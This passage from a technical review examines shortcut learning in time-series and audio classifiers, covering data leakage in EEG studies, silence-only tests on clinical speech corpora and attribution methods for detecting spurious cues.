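A case study can show that a shortcut arose in real recordings, how much accuracy depended on it and which step in the data collection caused it. Because researchers don't choose their cases at random, case studies don't show how common shortcuts are. Spampinato's result attracted attention because it was far better than earlier results. If a similar cue had improved a network's accuracy by only 3 points, nobody would have had a reason to record new data.

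The closest thing to a survey is an audit in the 2020 article. Li and colleagues examined 306 papers that either appeared in a review of deep learning for EEG or cited the work they were criticising. They excluded 180 that did not classify EEG data and four by the researchers they were criticising. They checked whether each of the remaining 122 used test recordings made close in time to the training recordings, and whether the classes appeared in the same order in both. About a third of the papers seemed free of these problems, about a third seemed to have them, and the rest gave too little detail to decide.

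Between one third and two thirds of the 122 papers have a risky design, depending on how the undecided ones are classified. This range doesn't apply to EEG research in general, because papers that cite a flawed study are more likely than others to have copied its design. Ten of the 122 used the same recordings. Ahmed and colleagues later listed 21 works that did so, all of which inherited one decision about the order of photographs. The 18 confounded papers on the Stanford dataset also share one collection of recordings. The number of affected papers therefore depends as much on a dataset's popularity as on how often shortcuts arise.

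The audit also measured exposure to a cue, which a network may not use. Li and colleagues did not retrain the networks from all 122 papers, so the audit does not show how many relied on time or how much accuracy they would lose without it. The three critical EEG studies are not independent, because Jeffrey Mark Siskind of Purdue University is an author of all of them. His judgement probably influenced what the studies examined, although their experiments do not depend on it.

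The audit suggests that careful data collection offers limited protection against shortcuts. In about a dozen papers, the original researchers had used blocks in a way that was sound for their own purpose, but others later reused the recordings with a split that introduced the problem. A new task or a different split can therefore introduce a shortcut into a dataset after it is published.

A real estimate would need a random sample of datasets and, for each one, test data in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. Such test data is much harder to get for some datasets than for others. For the Stanford data, it is enough to re-split the existing recordings, holding out one picture from each category at a time. For the 2017 data, no new split can separate class from time within a person, because each volunteer saw each class in only one block.

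## Detection by changing or withholding parts of the data

An auditor can look for shortcuts without examining a model's internals by changing the data and measuring accuracy again. The auditor can test the model on recordings from other people, sessions or devices, remove a suspicious part of the signal, or train a model on a part that should carry no information about the label. These tests work without a dataset known to be free of shortcuts, but they all require some knowledge of how the recordings were made.

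### Holding out whole people, sessions or devices

An auditor can train the same kind of model on two different splits of the data. The first split assigns recordings to the training and test sets at random. The second groups recordings by person, session or device and keeps each group entirely in one set. If accuracy is much higher with the random split, the model has gained from something that recordings in the same group share. The auditor needs to know which group each recording belongs to, and each class must include several groups.

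Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, with 49 patients who had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. They cut each person's EEG into two-second segments and trained a published one-dimensional convolutional network. The network was 99.8% accurate when segments were assigned at random, but 53.0% accurate when whole people were held out (confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%, which includes chance). All segments from one person have the same label, so a network can identify the person and output the label it learned for them.

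They also trained a network to tell whether a segment contained an epileptic seizure. Each patient supplied segments of both classes, so the network could not classify a segment just by recognising the patient. Accuracy fell less when whole patients were held out, from 79.1% to 65.1%. Of 63 published studies that used deep networks to identify disorders from EEG, only 17 clearly held out whole people throughout.

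The effect also occurs in models other than neural networks. In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its balanced accuracy fell from 95.6% to 61.0% for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's disease. Neighbouring segments overlapped by half, so the random split also put near-copies of training segments into the test set. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* used the same recordings of 121 children. Its classical models lost more than 24 percentage points when tested on children excluded from training, while a compact convolutional network still reached 72.7%.

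*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the two splits measure different things. On EEG-like data from 30 people, its classifier was 97.0% accurate on new segments that came mostly from people in the training data, and 71.0% accurate on new people. The first figure is the relevant one for a device that each user calibrates with their own brain signals. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compares over 100,000 trained models, also makes an exception for such devices. When the goal is to diagnose new patients, however, a classifier that relies on people's identity is using a shortcut.

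A model can score lower on new people even if it did not use identity, because the intended signal may vary between people. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that their network could have learned a different seizure pattern for each patient.

A network can still score well on new people by using a shortcut, because people in the same class may share a cue. In the Alzheimer's comparison, the patients were on average ten years older than the others. If the network had learned to detect age, testing it on people left out of training would not have revealed this.

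Splitting the data can miss a cue that is the same in the training and test sets. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a fake-news classifier that relied on publishers' house styles, which stayed the same throughout 2016 and 2017. Splitting the articles by date reduced average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. Splitting them by topic reduced it to 0.9475. Splitting by session, block or person, as *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends, can also miss a cue that stays the same across those groups.

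### Separating a shortcut from an ordinary shift

Recordings from a new device or hospital usually differ from the training data in many ways, and accuracy can fall even if the model uses no shortcut. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, measured this with sensor recordings of six human activities. They replaced 80% of the values with zeros and trained a convolutional network. In training, the remaining values were at the same randomly chosen times in every sensor channel. The network was 79.9% accurate on test series of the same kind, but only 68.9% when the times differed between channels. For five other patterns, which concentrated the remaining values in certain channels or parts of the series, accuracy was between 54% and 67%. The pattern of removed values in training was unrelated to the activities, so a shortcut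 cannot explain these losses.

In a second experiment, they created a shortcut by linking each activity to its own pattern of gaps. They then tested the network on series whose gaps matched the true activity, were unrelated to it, or matched a different one. As they strengthened the link in training, accuracy rose on the matching series and fell sharply on the conflicting ones, and the network more often predicted the activity linked to the gaps.

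As with the metal press, the pattern of errors helps to distinguish a shortcut from unfamiliarity. If the gaps confused the network only because they were unfamiliar, its errors on the conflicting series might be spread evenly over the five wrong activities, with about a fifth falling on the one that the gaps indicate. If the network had learned a shortcut, most of the errors would fall on that activity. To run this test, the auditor must know the cue and be able to control it, or at least find recordings where it points to the wrong class.

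A change in class proportions can also lower some scores. In the fake-news audit, splitting by topic made the positive class rare. The model still ranked most articles correctly, but its F1 score fell sharply because the decision threshold no longer suited the data. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem because it does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

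Another way to limit ordinary shift is to select test cases from the same source so that the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, did this with voice, cough and breathing recordings from 67,842 people with known test results. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split, but 0.619 on a test set where infected and uninfected people matched in age, gender and reported symptoms. Training on matched data as well raised the AUC on the matched test set only to 0.635.

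Most of these people had taken a test because they felt ill. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the participants, compared with 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected, so a classifier could do well by detecting symptoms in the audio. Coppock and colleagues wanted a signal that people could not notice themselves, because a questionnaire can record symptoms more easily, although COVID-19 does cause coughing and a cough is a legitimate sign for some purposes. In a simulated general population, a classifier that used only symptoms and demographic data reached an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio classifier.

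Matching can only control for recorded attributes. The AUC of 0.619 that remains after matching could come from the disease, unreported symptoms, or the room where a person made the recording.

### Removing or replacing a suspected part

In a removal test, the auditor changes a suspicious interval, frequency band or mean level in the test series and reruns the model without retraining it. The auditor also makes an equally large change elsewhere as a control. If changing the suspected part lowers accuracy much more than the control does, the model probably relies on that part. The auditor has to guess where to look, and someone who knows the task must decide whether the part is a shortcut or the intended signal.

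The measured drop in accuracy depends on what replaces the removed part. In the earlier example, where each positive series starts with a spike of 3, the linear classifier is 97% accurate on series like those in training. If the auditor sets every first value to 0, accuracy falls to 54%, because the classifier treats a missing spike as evidence for the negative class. If the auditor uses 1.5, the average over both classes, accuracy falls to 84%, the same as for a classifier trained without the spike. Both tests show that the classifier relies on the first value, but the drop is 43 percentage points in one and 13 in the other.

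Replacing a value with its average can also produce an input unlike the training data. With a spike of 10, the average first value is 5, but nearly all first values in training are close to 0 or 10. A linear classifier still treats 5 as neutral, but a neural network could give almost any answer because its training data contained few, if any, such examples.

Deleting a whole interval causes a similar problem. Replacing it with zeros creates artificial edges, like those from zero padding at the ends of a series, and a network may react to these edges rather than to the loss of the cue. Such effects can be large. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the network lost 11 points when the zeros were in unfamiliar places, even though every channel still had values throughout the series.

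Interpolating across a removed stretch avoids an abrupt jump but leaves that part of the series unusually smooth. Replacing the removed stretch with the same stretch from a series of the other class keeps the values realistic, except perhaps at the joins, and lets the auditor check whether the prediction changes to the other class.

Filtering out a frequency band removes a hum from the whole series, but it also removes any part of the intended signal in that band and can add ripples around sharp events. A filter that removes slow voltages still leaves slow changes in the strength of fast activity, as in the block-design EEG recordings. Subtracting each series' mean removes a constant offset, but every series then has a mean of zero, which may have been typical of one class in the training data.

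Retraining on altered data avoids most of these problems, because the new model has seen altered series during training. However, it measures how well a new model can perform without the suspected part, not how much the original model relied on it.

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a speech network pre-trained on unlabelled recordings, to distinguish patients from healthy people. They used the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of speech for this task, in which each person describes a drawing to an interviewer. The network reached 97.2% accuracy. When they used software to suppress steady background noise, evened out the volume and trained the network again, accuracy fell to 82.0%.

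The same processing hardly changed accuracy on a Mandarin corpus used as a control (81.0% before and 80.7% after). It evidently did little harm to the useful information in those recordings, so the fall on the Pitt corpus probably came from removing a cue in the noise or volume. The control is not conclusive, since the two corpora differ in language and recording conditions.

### Training on silence

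The third test uses a part of each recording where the intended signal should be absent. The auditor trains a new model on this part alone and compares its accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. If the model is clearly more accurate, the part carries information about the label.

Liu and colleagues extracted the pauses from each interview, joined them together and used the first 35 seconds. They included only one recording per person. ADReSS and ADReSSo in the table are challenge datasets whose organisers took recordings from the Pitt corpus, removed noise and evened out the volume.

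| Corpus | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, noise and volume corrected | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, noise and volume corrected | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |

The network made only about three errors on the silences of 260 people in the original Pitt corpus. Of the 267 people in that selection, 168 (about 63%) were patients, so the network's 63.1% accuracy after processing is no better than always answering "Alzheimer's". On ADReSSo, where the two classes are almost equal, the 61.3% accuracy suggests that a weak cue remained.

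Pauses may carry medical information, since people with Alzheimer's may pause for longer. Liu and colleagues joined the pauses together, which removed information about their total length, but shorter pauses still produce more joins in 35 seconds. This was also true of the Mandarin recordings, where accuracy on silence was close to chance, so pause length is unlikely to explain the 98.9%. Background noise is the more plausible cause.

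An earlier study, *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022), found the same problem in recordings of dysarthria, a speech disorder involving impaired muscle control. It tested seven classification methods on the two corpora, in which patients' recordings were noisier on average. On the non-speech parts of UA-Speech, six of the methods were between 84.5% and 100% accurate. On TORGO, a convolutional network was 53.3% accurate on speech and 77.8% on non-speech. The study tested every model on a speaker left out of its training data, but this did not expose the shortcut because patients' recordings were noisier as a group.

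For the seventh method, Schu and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of an unchanged wav2vec 2.0 network. It was 58.3% accurate on the non-speech parts of UA-Speech, not far above the 54% from always giving the same answer. Accuracy rose to 97.6% when they also fine-tuned the network. A score near chance may therefore mean only that the chosen model cannot detect the cue, so it's worth trying more than one kind of model.

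### An audit of five clinical speech corpora

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) extends the silence test to five collections. Jouaiti and Ma extracted three sets of sound features from each recording and trained gradient boosting models, which add decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The table shows weighted F1 scores (the average of each class's F1 score, weighted by class size) for the wav2vec 2.0 features.

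| Corpus | Label | First second | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

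For TORGO, silence was more informative than the full recording, which fits the earlier result. But TORGO has only 15 speakers, and about 20% of them were in the test set, so the score depends on roughly three people. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma classified the recording site instead. Their result shows that sites leave a detectable trace in the recordings, which could become a shortcut if the sites differed in their share of patients.

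For depression, always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66 if the test set had the same mix of people as the whole corpus. Classifiers using silence scored 0.67 and 0.66 with the two feature sets other than wav2vec 2.0, so the evidence for a cue in the silence depends on the wav2vec 2.0 features. For MDVR-KCL, classifiers scored well below their full-recording results when using silence, with all three feature sets, which gives little support to the idea that noise explains the results on that corpus.

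The first second of a recording is a useful test only if the participant has not started speaking. That second contained no detectable speech in 85% of TORGO recordings but in only 10% of Neurovoz recordings, so the Neurovoz result of 0.72 may come from ordinary speech.

Removing noise also gave inconsistent results. With one of the other feature sets, it raised the silence score for MDVR-KCL from 0.52 to 0.87, though the test set had only about seven people. Jouaiti and Ma suspected that loudness was a cue in TORGO and adjusted all its recordings to the same level. The silence score was still 0.92, so loudness cannot have been the only cue. They acknowledge that they have not identified the sources of these cues.

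### Mean and standard deviation as a baseline

Sensor data often has no equivalent of silence in audio, but researchers can still withhold the order of the values from a model. Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023), in *Never a Dull Moment*, reduced every series in the UCR archive to its mean and standard deviation and trained a linear classifier on these two numbers. Averaged over 30 splits, its accuracy was better than chance on 69 of the 128 datasets and 100% on two.

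One of the two, InsectEPGRegularTrain, contains voltages from a circuit that connects an insect to its food source. Each class has a characteristic average voltage, and an accuracy of 100% does not show why. If the voltage level reflects what the insect is doing, it is a legitimate feature and a simple classifier is enough, but if it reflects how someone set up the circuit on a particular day, it is a shortcut.

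The other is GunPointOldVersusYoung, where the "young" class has a lower mean and standard deviation. Henderson and colleagues attribute this to a shorter actor with a shorter arm, but both classes contain the same two adults, so a change in the camera or the processing seems more likely. They also cite an earlier analysis in which a camera tilt of about 1.9 degrees was enough to reduce accuracy sharply on this dataset. The cue is legitimate for this task, but a small change in the set-up would make it unreliable.

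A classifier that used only the means and standard deviations of activity in 82 brain regions distinguished brain scans of people with schizophrenia from those of healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. Adding 22 other features per region reduced the accuracy to 63.6%. The patients were on average five years older than the healthy group and more often male, so the classifier may have detected differences in age and sex rather than the disease.

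Z-normalising the series removes all the information this baseline uses, so its failure on a z-normalised dataset is not evidence for or against other cues.

A similar baseline uses only the pattern of missing values. In intensive-care records, Kim and colleagues predicted deaths much better than chance from which measurements staff had taken and when, without using the results. Doctors monitor patients more closely as their condition worsens, so the pattern reflects real medical judgement. But the predictions became much less accurate in other regions, where hospitals measure at different rates.

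### A cue that is available but unused

If a model trained only on silence or on two summary numbers classifies accurately, the data contain a cue, but a network that receives the full series may not use it. On TORGO, a support vector machine that used averaged features of the sound spectrum was 88.9% accurate on non-speech but 57.8% accurate on complete recordings. The complete recordings contained the same noise, but the model could not use it once speech was mixed in. On UA-Speech, the same method was 100% accurate on both.

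Liu and colleagues also trained a network, wav2vec 2.0, on speech instead of silence. They used only the participants' speech from the Pitt corpus, then tested the network on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions. It predicted the participant's diagnosis with 83.1% accuracy, compared with 64.1% in the same experiment on the Mandarin corpus. The interviewers did not have Alzheimer's, so the network must have used something other than signs of the disease in the speaker's voice, probably the background noise. However, the interviewers may have spoken differently to patients, which could explain part of the result in both languages. The tests also seem to have included sessions from the training set, so the network may have recognised individual sessions instead of a noise common to all patients.

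## Detection by explaining the model's predictions

An auditor has to guess which part of a signal is suspicious before removing it. Attribution methods can suggest one, and they need only a trained model and some series, even if every series contains the shortcut. The auditor still has to recognise the cue in the attribution scores and decide whether it belongs to the task.

### Integrated gradients on a short series

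Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. In their original version, the attribution of time step t is

eₜ = (xₜ − x̄ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xₜ dα,

where f is the model's output, x the series, x̄ the baseline, often a series of zeros, and α the fraction covered so far of the straight path from x̄ to x. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a number of points on the path.

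In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the averaging changes nothing. Averaging matters when a network responds to a value only above some threshold. Take the output f(x) = max(0, x₁ − 4) + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃, whose first term detects spikes, and the series 10, 2, −1. As x₁ rises from 0 to 10, it passes 4 when α is 0.4. The gradient with respect to x₁ is therefore 0 for the first 40% of the path and 1 for the rest, an average of 0.6.

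| Time step | Value | Gradient at the series | Average gradient on the path | Attribution | Attribution with absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The attributions add up to 6.5, the difference between the output for the series and for the baseline. Multiplying each value by its final gradient takes less computation, but would give the first step 10, more than the whole output. The last column shows the version that Kraus and colleagues use, which multiplies by the absolute distance |xₜ − x̄ₜ|. These attributions no longer add up to the output, but they have an advantage for periodic cues.

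### Why a map over time hides a hum

A list of scores per time step displays a point shortcut well because one step stands out, but no single step stands out in a hum. The table below shows an eight-step series that combines a hum, which repeats every four steps, with a gesture, which raises the second half by 5. The model is linear and its weights follow the hum, so it responds only to the hum.

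| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hum | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gesture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Series | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Attribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The gesture contributes 5 − 5 = 0 to the output, yet the largest attributions, 6 and −4, fall there. Each attribution is a weight times the whole value at that step, so the map mostly follows the height of the signal. An auditor who saw this map would probably conclude that the model uses the gesture.

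Averaging the maps of many series doesn't help if the hum starts at a different point of its cycle in each one. The time steps with high scores then differ from series to series, so the average map is nearly flat.

### Carrying relevance into the frequency domain

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, solved this problem without retraining the model. They used the discrete Fourier transform, which represents a series as a constant plus waves that complete one cycle over its length, two cycles, and so on. Converting a series into waves and back leaves it unchanged, so they could place the conversion in front of the trained network and calculate how much each wave contributed to its predictions.

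Their main method starts from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution, until every time step n has a relevance Rₙ. The Fourier step then divides each Rₙ among the waves in proportion to what each wave contributes to the value xₙ:

Rₖ = (rₖ/√N) Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) · Rₙ/xₙ,

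where rₖ and φₖ are the amplitude and phase of wave k, and n counts the time steps from 0. (The article's printed formula omits the factor 1/√N and has the opposite sign before the phase, but only this form makes the shares add up to the original total.) In the eight-step example, the whole relevance of 4 falls on the wave with two cycles per series, which is the hum. The gesture gets nothing.

The method has the opposite weakness, because it spreads the relevance of a brief event across all frequencies. For example, if a series of eight steps is zero except for a spike at one step, its eight Fourier components all have the same size. If a model uses only that spike, the method assigns each component an eighth of the relevance. An auditor therefore needs both the time map and the frequency map.

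Kraus and colleagues adapted the idea more simply, by treating the attributions themselves as a time series and applying the Fourier transform to them. For the hum alone, ordinary integrated gradients gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which has a constant part and a wave at twice the hum's frequency. Using the absolute distance instead gives 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and the transform then shows the hum's frequency.

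Vielhaben and colleagues first tested their method on artificial series in which a network had to detect any combination of four known frequencies. The correct frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance with little noise and 80% with strong noise, compared with only 51% and 46% for plain gradients. Integrated gradients did exactly as well as LRP because the small network was almost linear.

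They then planted a shortcut in recordings of 60 people speaking the digits zero to nine by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the zeros only. A network trained on these recordings classified 98% of all noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. For one spoken zero, the article compares this network's relevance with that of a network trained on the original data. In the time map, both networks spread their relevance almost evenly over the spoken part. In the frequency map, the relevance of the network trained with added noise lay below 50 Hz, while the other network used the pitch of the voice and its overtones.

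The time map also showed that the first network used the silence before and after the digit. An auditor who knew that silence should be irrelevant could have noticed this, but could not have told from the time map what in the silence the network was using. Vielhaben and colleagues' conclusion that only the frequency map can reveal this shortcut is therefore slightly too strong.

Two networks classified speakers by sex from the same recordings. The one that received the frequencies directly was 98% accurate, compared with 92% for the one that received the waveform. For female speakers, the more accurate network also used frequencies of 18 to 20 Hz, which are far below any human voice and which nobody had planted. Vielhaben and colleagues attribute these frequencies to noise, but they did not test whether removing them would lower the accuracy.

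### An ECG classifier and the mean of the signal

The ECG example is less clear. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort single heartbeats from 47 people into five categories, with an accuracy of 95.3%. For a typical normal beat, the time map was reassuring because it highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp peak that cardiologists examine. But the frequency map assigned much of the relevance to the constant component, the mean of the signal. This component had the highest relevance in 44.3% of the test beats, which Vielhaben and colleagues call a majority. They describe the network as a Clever Hans because cardiologists do not diagnose from the mean.

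The mean's high relevance may not indicate a shortcut. In a series without negative values, no wave can have a larger Fourier amplitude than the constant component. If the model's effective weights Rₙ/xₙ aren't negative either, the formula above gives no single component more relevance than the constant one, even if the model uses only the QRS peak. If the beats were scaled to lie above zero, some of the 44.3% could come from the scaling. The mean could also carry medical information. The beats had been padded to a fixed length, and if the padding is zeros, a short beat has a lower mean. This could help identify premature beats, one of the five categories, because timing matters for them. Subtracting the mean from the test beats and running the network again would show whether the network depends on the mean, but the article reports no such test.

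### Finding coughs in emotional speech

An auditor can also obtain attributions without access to a model's gradients, by masking parts of the input. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025). They cut a recording into 100-millisecond segments and made 3,000 copies, each with about 20% to 40% of the segments silenced or replaced with noise. They ran the classifier on every copy and trained a second model to predict the classifier's output from which segments were masked. The explanation consists of the segments that most affect the second model's predictions. A random forest worked better as the second model than linear models, presumably because the effect of masking one segment depends on which others are masked.

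To test whether the explanations reveal shortcuts, they added a cough at a random place in every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, and the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. For one recording, the article also shows the explanation for a classifier trained without coughs. That explanation highlighted the word "great" most strongly but also gave the cough some importance.

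A loud, unfamiliar sound may affect any classifier, and the article gives no average AUC for the classifier trained without coughs to compare with the 0.92. The result shows that the method can find a brief cue at an unknown position, but it doesn't measure how well the method distinguishes a learned shortcut from an ordinary disturbance.

### From single explanations to patterns across a class

A person can study a few dozen explanations, but a shortcut may occur in only some of thousands of recordings. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) therefore groups similar explanations before anyone inspects them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for images. The auditor computes an attribution map for every sample of a class, measures how similar each pair of maps is, and links each map to those most like it. The auditor then computes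 a matrix of this network, called the graph Laplacian, whose eigenvalues indicate how many groups there are. If the links form two groups with no connection between them, two eigenvalues are zero. A clear gap after the first few small eigenvalues also suggests that number of groups. Finally, the auditor looks at examples from each group.

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 gun draws by the reach for the holster and the other 20 by a click at the start. The maps form two groups, and the auditor can find the click by inspecting the smaller one. For datasets with many classes, Anders and colleagues added a score for how clearly the groups within each class separate, so that the auditor can start with the most suspicious class.

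SpRAy needs variation within the class. If every positive series contains the same spike, as in the experiments of Ibarra and colleagues, all the maps highlight the first step and form a single group. With time series, two maps that show the same cough at different times may also count as dissimilar. Grouping the frequency maps instead should solve this for a hum with varying phase, although Anders and colleagues tested only images.

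In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes replace the grouping of maps with written descriptions. They keep the most influential tenth of each recording and silence the rest. Six audio-language models, which take in sound and produce text, each describe what remains. A language model then uses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class to list five recurring sounds that distinguish that class from the others. The pipeline keeps a sound only if at least three of the six models support it.

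They tested the pipeline with sounds that occur together in real recordings. They chose five target classes and one accompanying sound for each. For every pair they built two datasets of 500 clips per class, one where the accompanying sound occurs in all clips of the target class and one where it never occurs. The clips of the other four classes were the same in both datasets. The table gives results for the networks trained with the accompanying sound. Recall here is the average of the share of target clips recognised as the target and the share of other clips recognised as something else.

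| Target | Accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it | Matching description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |

Recall fell significantly without the accompanying sound in four of the five pairs, so the networks had learned four shortcuts. The pipeline identified three of them. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "Continuous Sound", which would help an auditor who went back and listened to the clips. One of the six audio-language models identified the wind and would have got every case right on its own, but nobody could have known in advance which model to choose.

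The article reports no false alarms, meaning that the pipeline never named the accompanying sound when the network hadn't learned it. An auditor who didn't already know which sound to look for would have had a harder time. For a network trained on applause without laughter, the pipeline listed "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion" as well as "Applause". The beeps were probably fragments of music cut short by the silencing, and "Explosion" was a mislabeled burst of clapping. The crowd noise was real, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related labels, and it might be another shortcut.

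The method also requires a cue that can be named. Laughter and speech are easy to name, but the drift of an electrode or a slight change in the curve of a metal press is hard to describe, even for someone who has noticed it.

### Penalising attributions in marked regions

Once an explanation has pointed to a region, an auditor can check the diagnosis by training the network again while discouraging it from using that region. Kraus and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. A person marks each suspicious time step of a series x with a 1 and all others with a 0, which gives a mask a(x). With D training series and attributions e(x), the penalty is

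L_time = (1/D) Σₓ (e(x) · a(x))²,

where the product is taken step by step and the squares are added up. If the first step of the three-step example is marked, its attribution of 6 adds 36 to the sum, and halving the attribution reduces this to 9. The attributions of unmarked steps cost nothing. A second penalty, L_freq, does the same for marked frequencies, using the real and imaginary parts of the Fourier transform of e(x). The complete loss is

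L = L_class + λ₁ L_time + λ₂ L_freq,

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

On the metal-press data, the convolutional network's attributions were concentrated in two regions in the middle of the curve that depend on press speed. When Kraus and colleagues penalised attribution to these regions, test accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The new attributions pointed to further speed-dependent regions, and with four regions penalised, accuracy reached 0.82. The total gain of 0.16 is only about 2.3 times its standard error over five runs, because the uncorrected network's accuracy varied widely from run to run.

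This supports the diagnosis, because discouraging the use of the marked regions should have lowered accuracy if they had contained mainly the intended signal. Accuracy still fell short of the 0.95 reached with matched speeds in training, which suggests that the network was still using traces of speed elsewhere or had lost some useful signal along with the shortcut.

If accuracy did not improve, the result would be harder to interpret. On the Sleep dataset with both planted patterns, test accuracy was 0.10. Penalising only the interval raised it to 0.24, penalising only the frequency lowered it to 0.04, and penalising both raised it to 0.48. An auditor who had marked only the frequency would have wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

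The check requires test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Without such data, the auditor of the metal press would have seen only that training accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.95. Marking by hand can be limited to a small share of the data. On one dataset with planted patterns, marks on 5% of the training series were enough for a large improvement, and the method still worked when up to 10% of the marks were incorrect. In those experiments, however, the marks came from the known positions of the planted patterns. Kraus and colleagues suggest that using a language model or grouping the explanations could replace some of the manual work, with some loss of precision.

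Anders and colleagues object that penalties of this kind do not guarantee that a network stops using the cue. Other researchers have shown that a network's attribution maps can be changed arbitrarily without changing its predictions, so a network could satisfy the penalty and still use the cue. Low attributions after retraining are therefore weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, and the rise in test accuracy is much better evidence.

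### How far the scores can be trusted

Different attribution methods can give very different maps for the same model and series. To find out which map is right, researchers usually remove the time steps with the highest scores and measure how much the model's output changes. The result depends on what replaces the removed values, as it does when auditors test suspected cues by removing them. *GRAIL* (2026), which tests explanations of ECG and industrial-sensor classifiers, therefore scores each method twice, once with neutral replacement values that may look unlike real data and once with realistic, regenerated values.

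An attribution method can also work well on average but poorly for a particular series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested attributions for a forecasting model on 30 randomly chosen series. Removing time steps in order of their scores had a clearly larger effect than removing them in random order (p < 0.001). But the standard deviation of this advantage across series was about as large as its mean. If the advantage is normally distributed, the scores would do worse than a random order in about 16% of series. This is a reason to look for patterns across many explanations before suspecting a shortcut.

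Artificial data avoid the removal problem because researchers know where the informative part lies. Baer's (2026) *xaitimesynth* software hides a class-specific pattern in a background signal, records its position and measures how well an attribution method finds it. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) applies both the removal test and the known-position test to the same artificial series to investigate why measured quality can differ between classes. The two tests can give conflicting results. When Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues explained a model that counts drum beats, one method ranked best on the removal test but worst when judged against the known beat positions.

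In the studies from 2023, the results depended heavily on the choice of test. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, compared six methods on three kinds of network and three datasets. Shapley value sampling, which averages the effect of adding a time step to many random selections of the others, was best or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same quantity by fitting a linear model to masked copies, came last in all nine and did worse than a random order in four.

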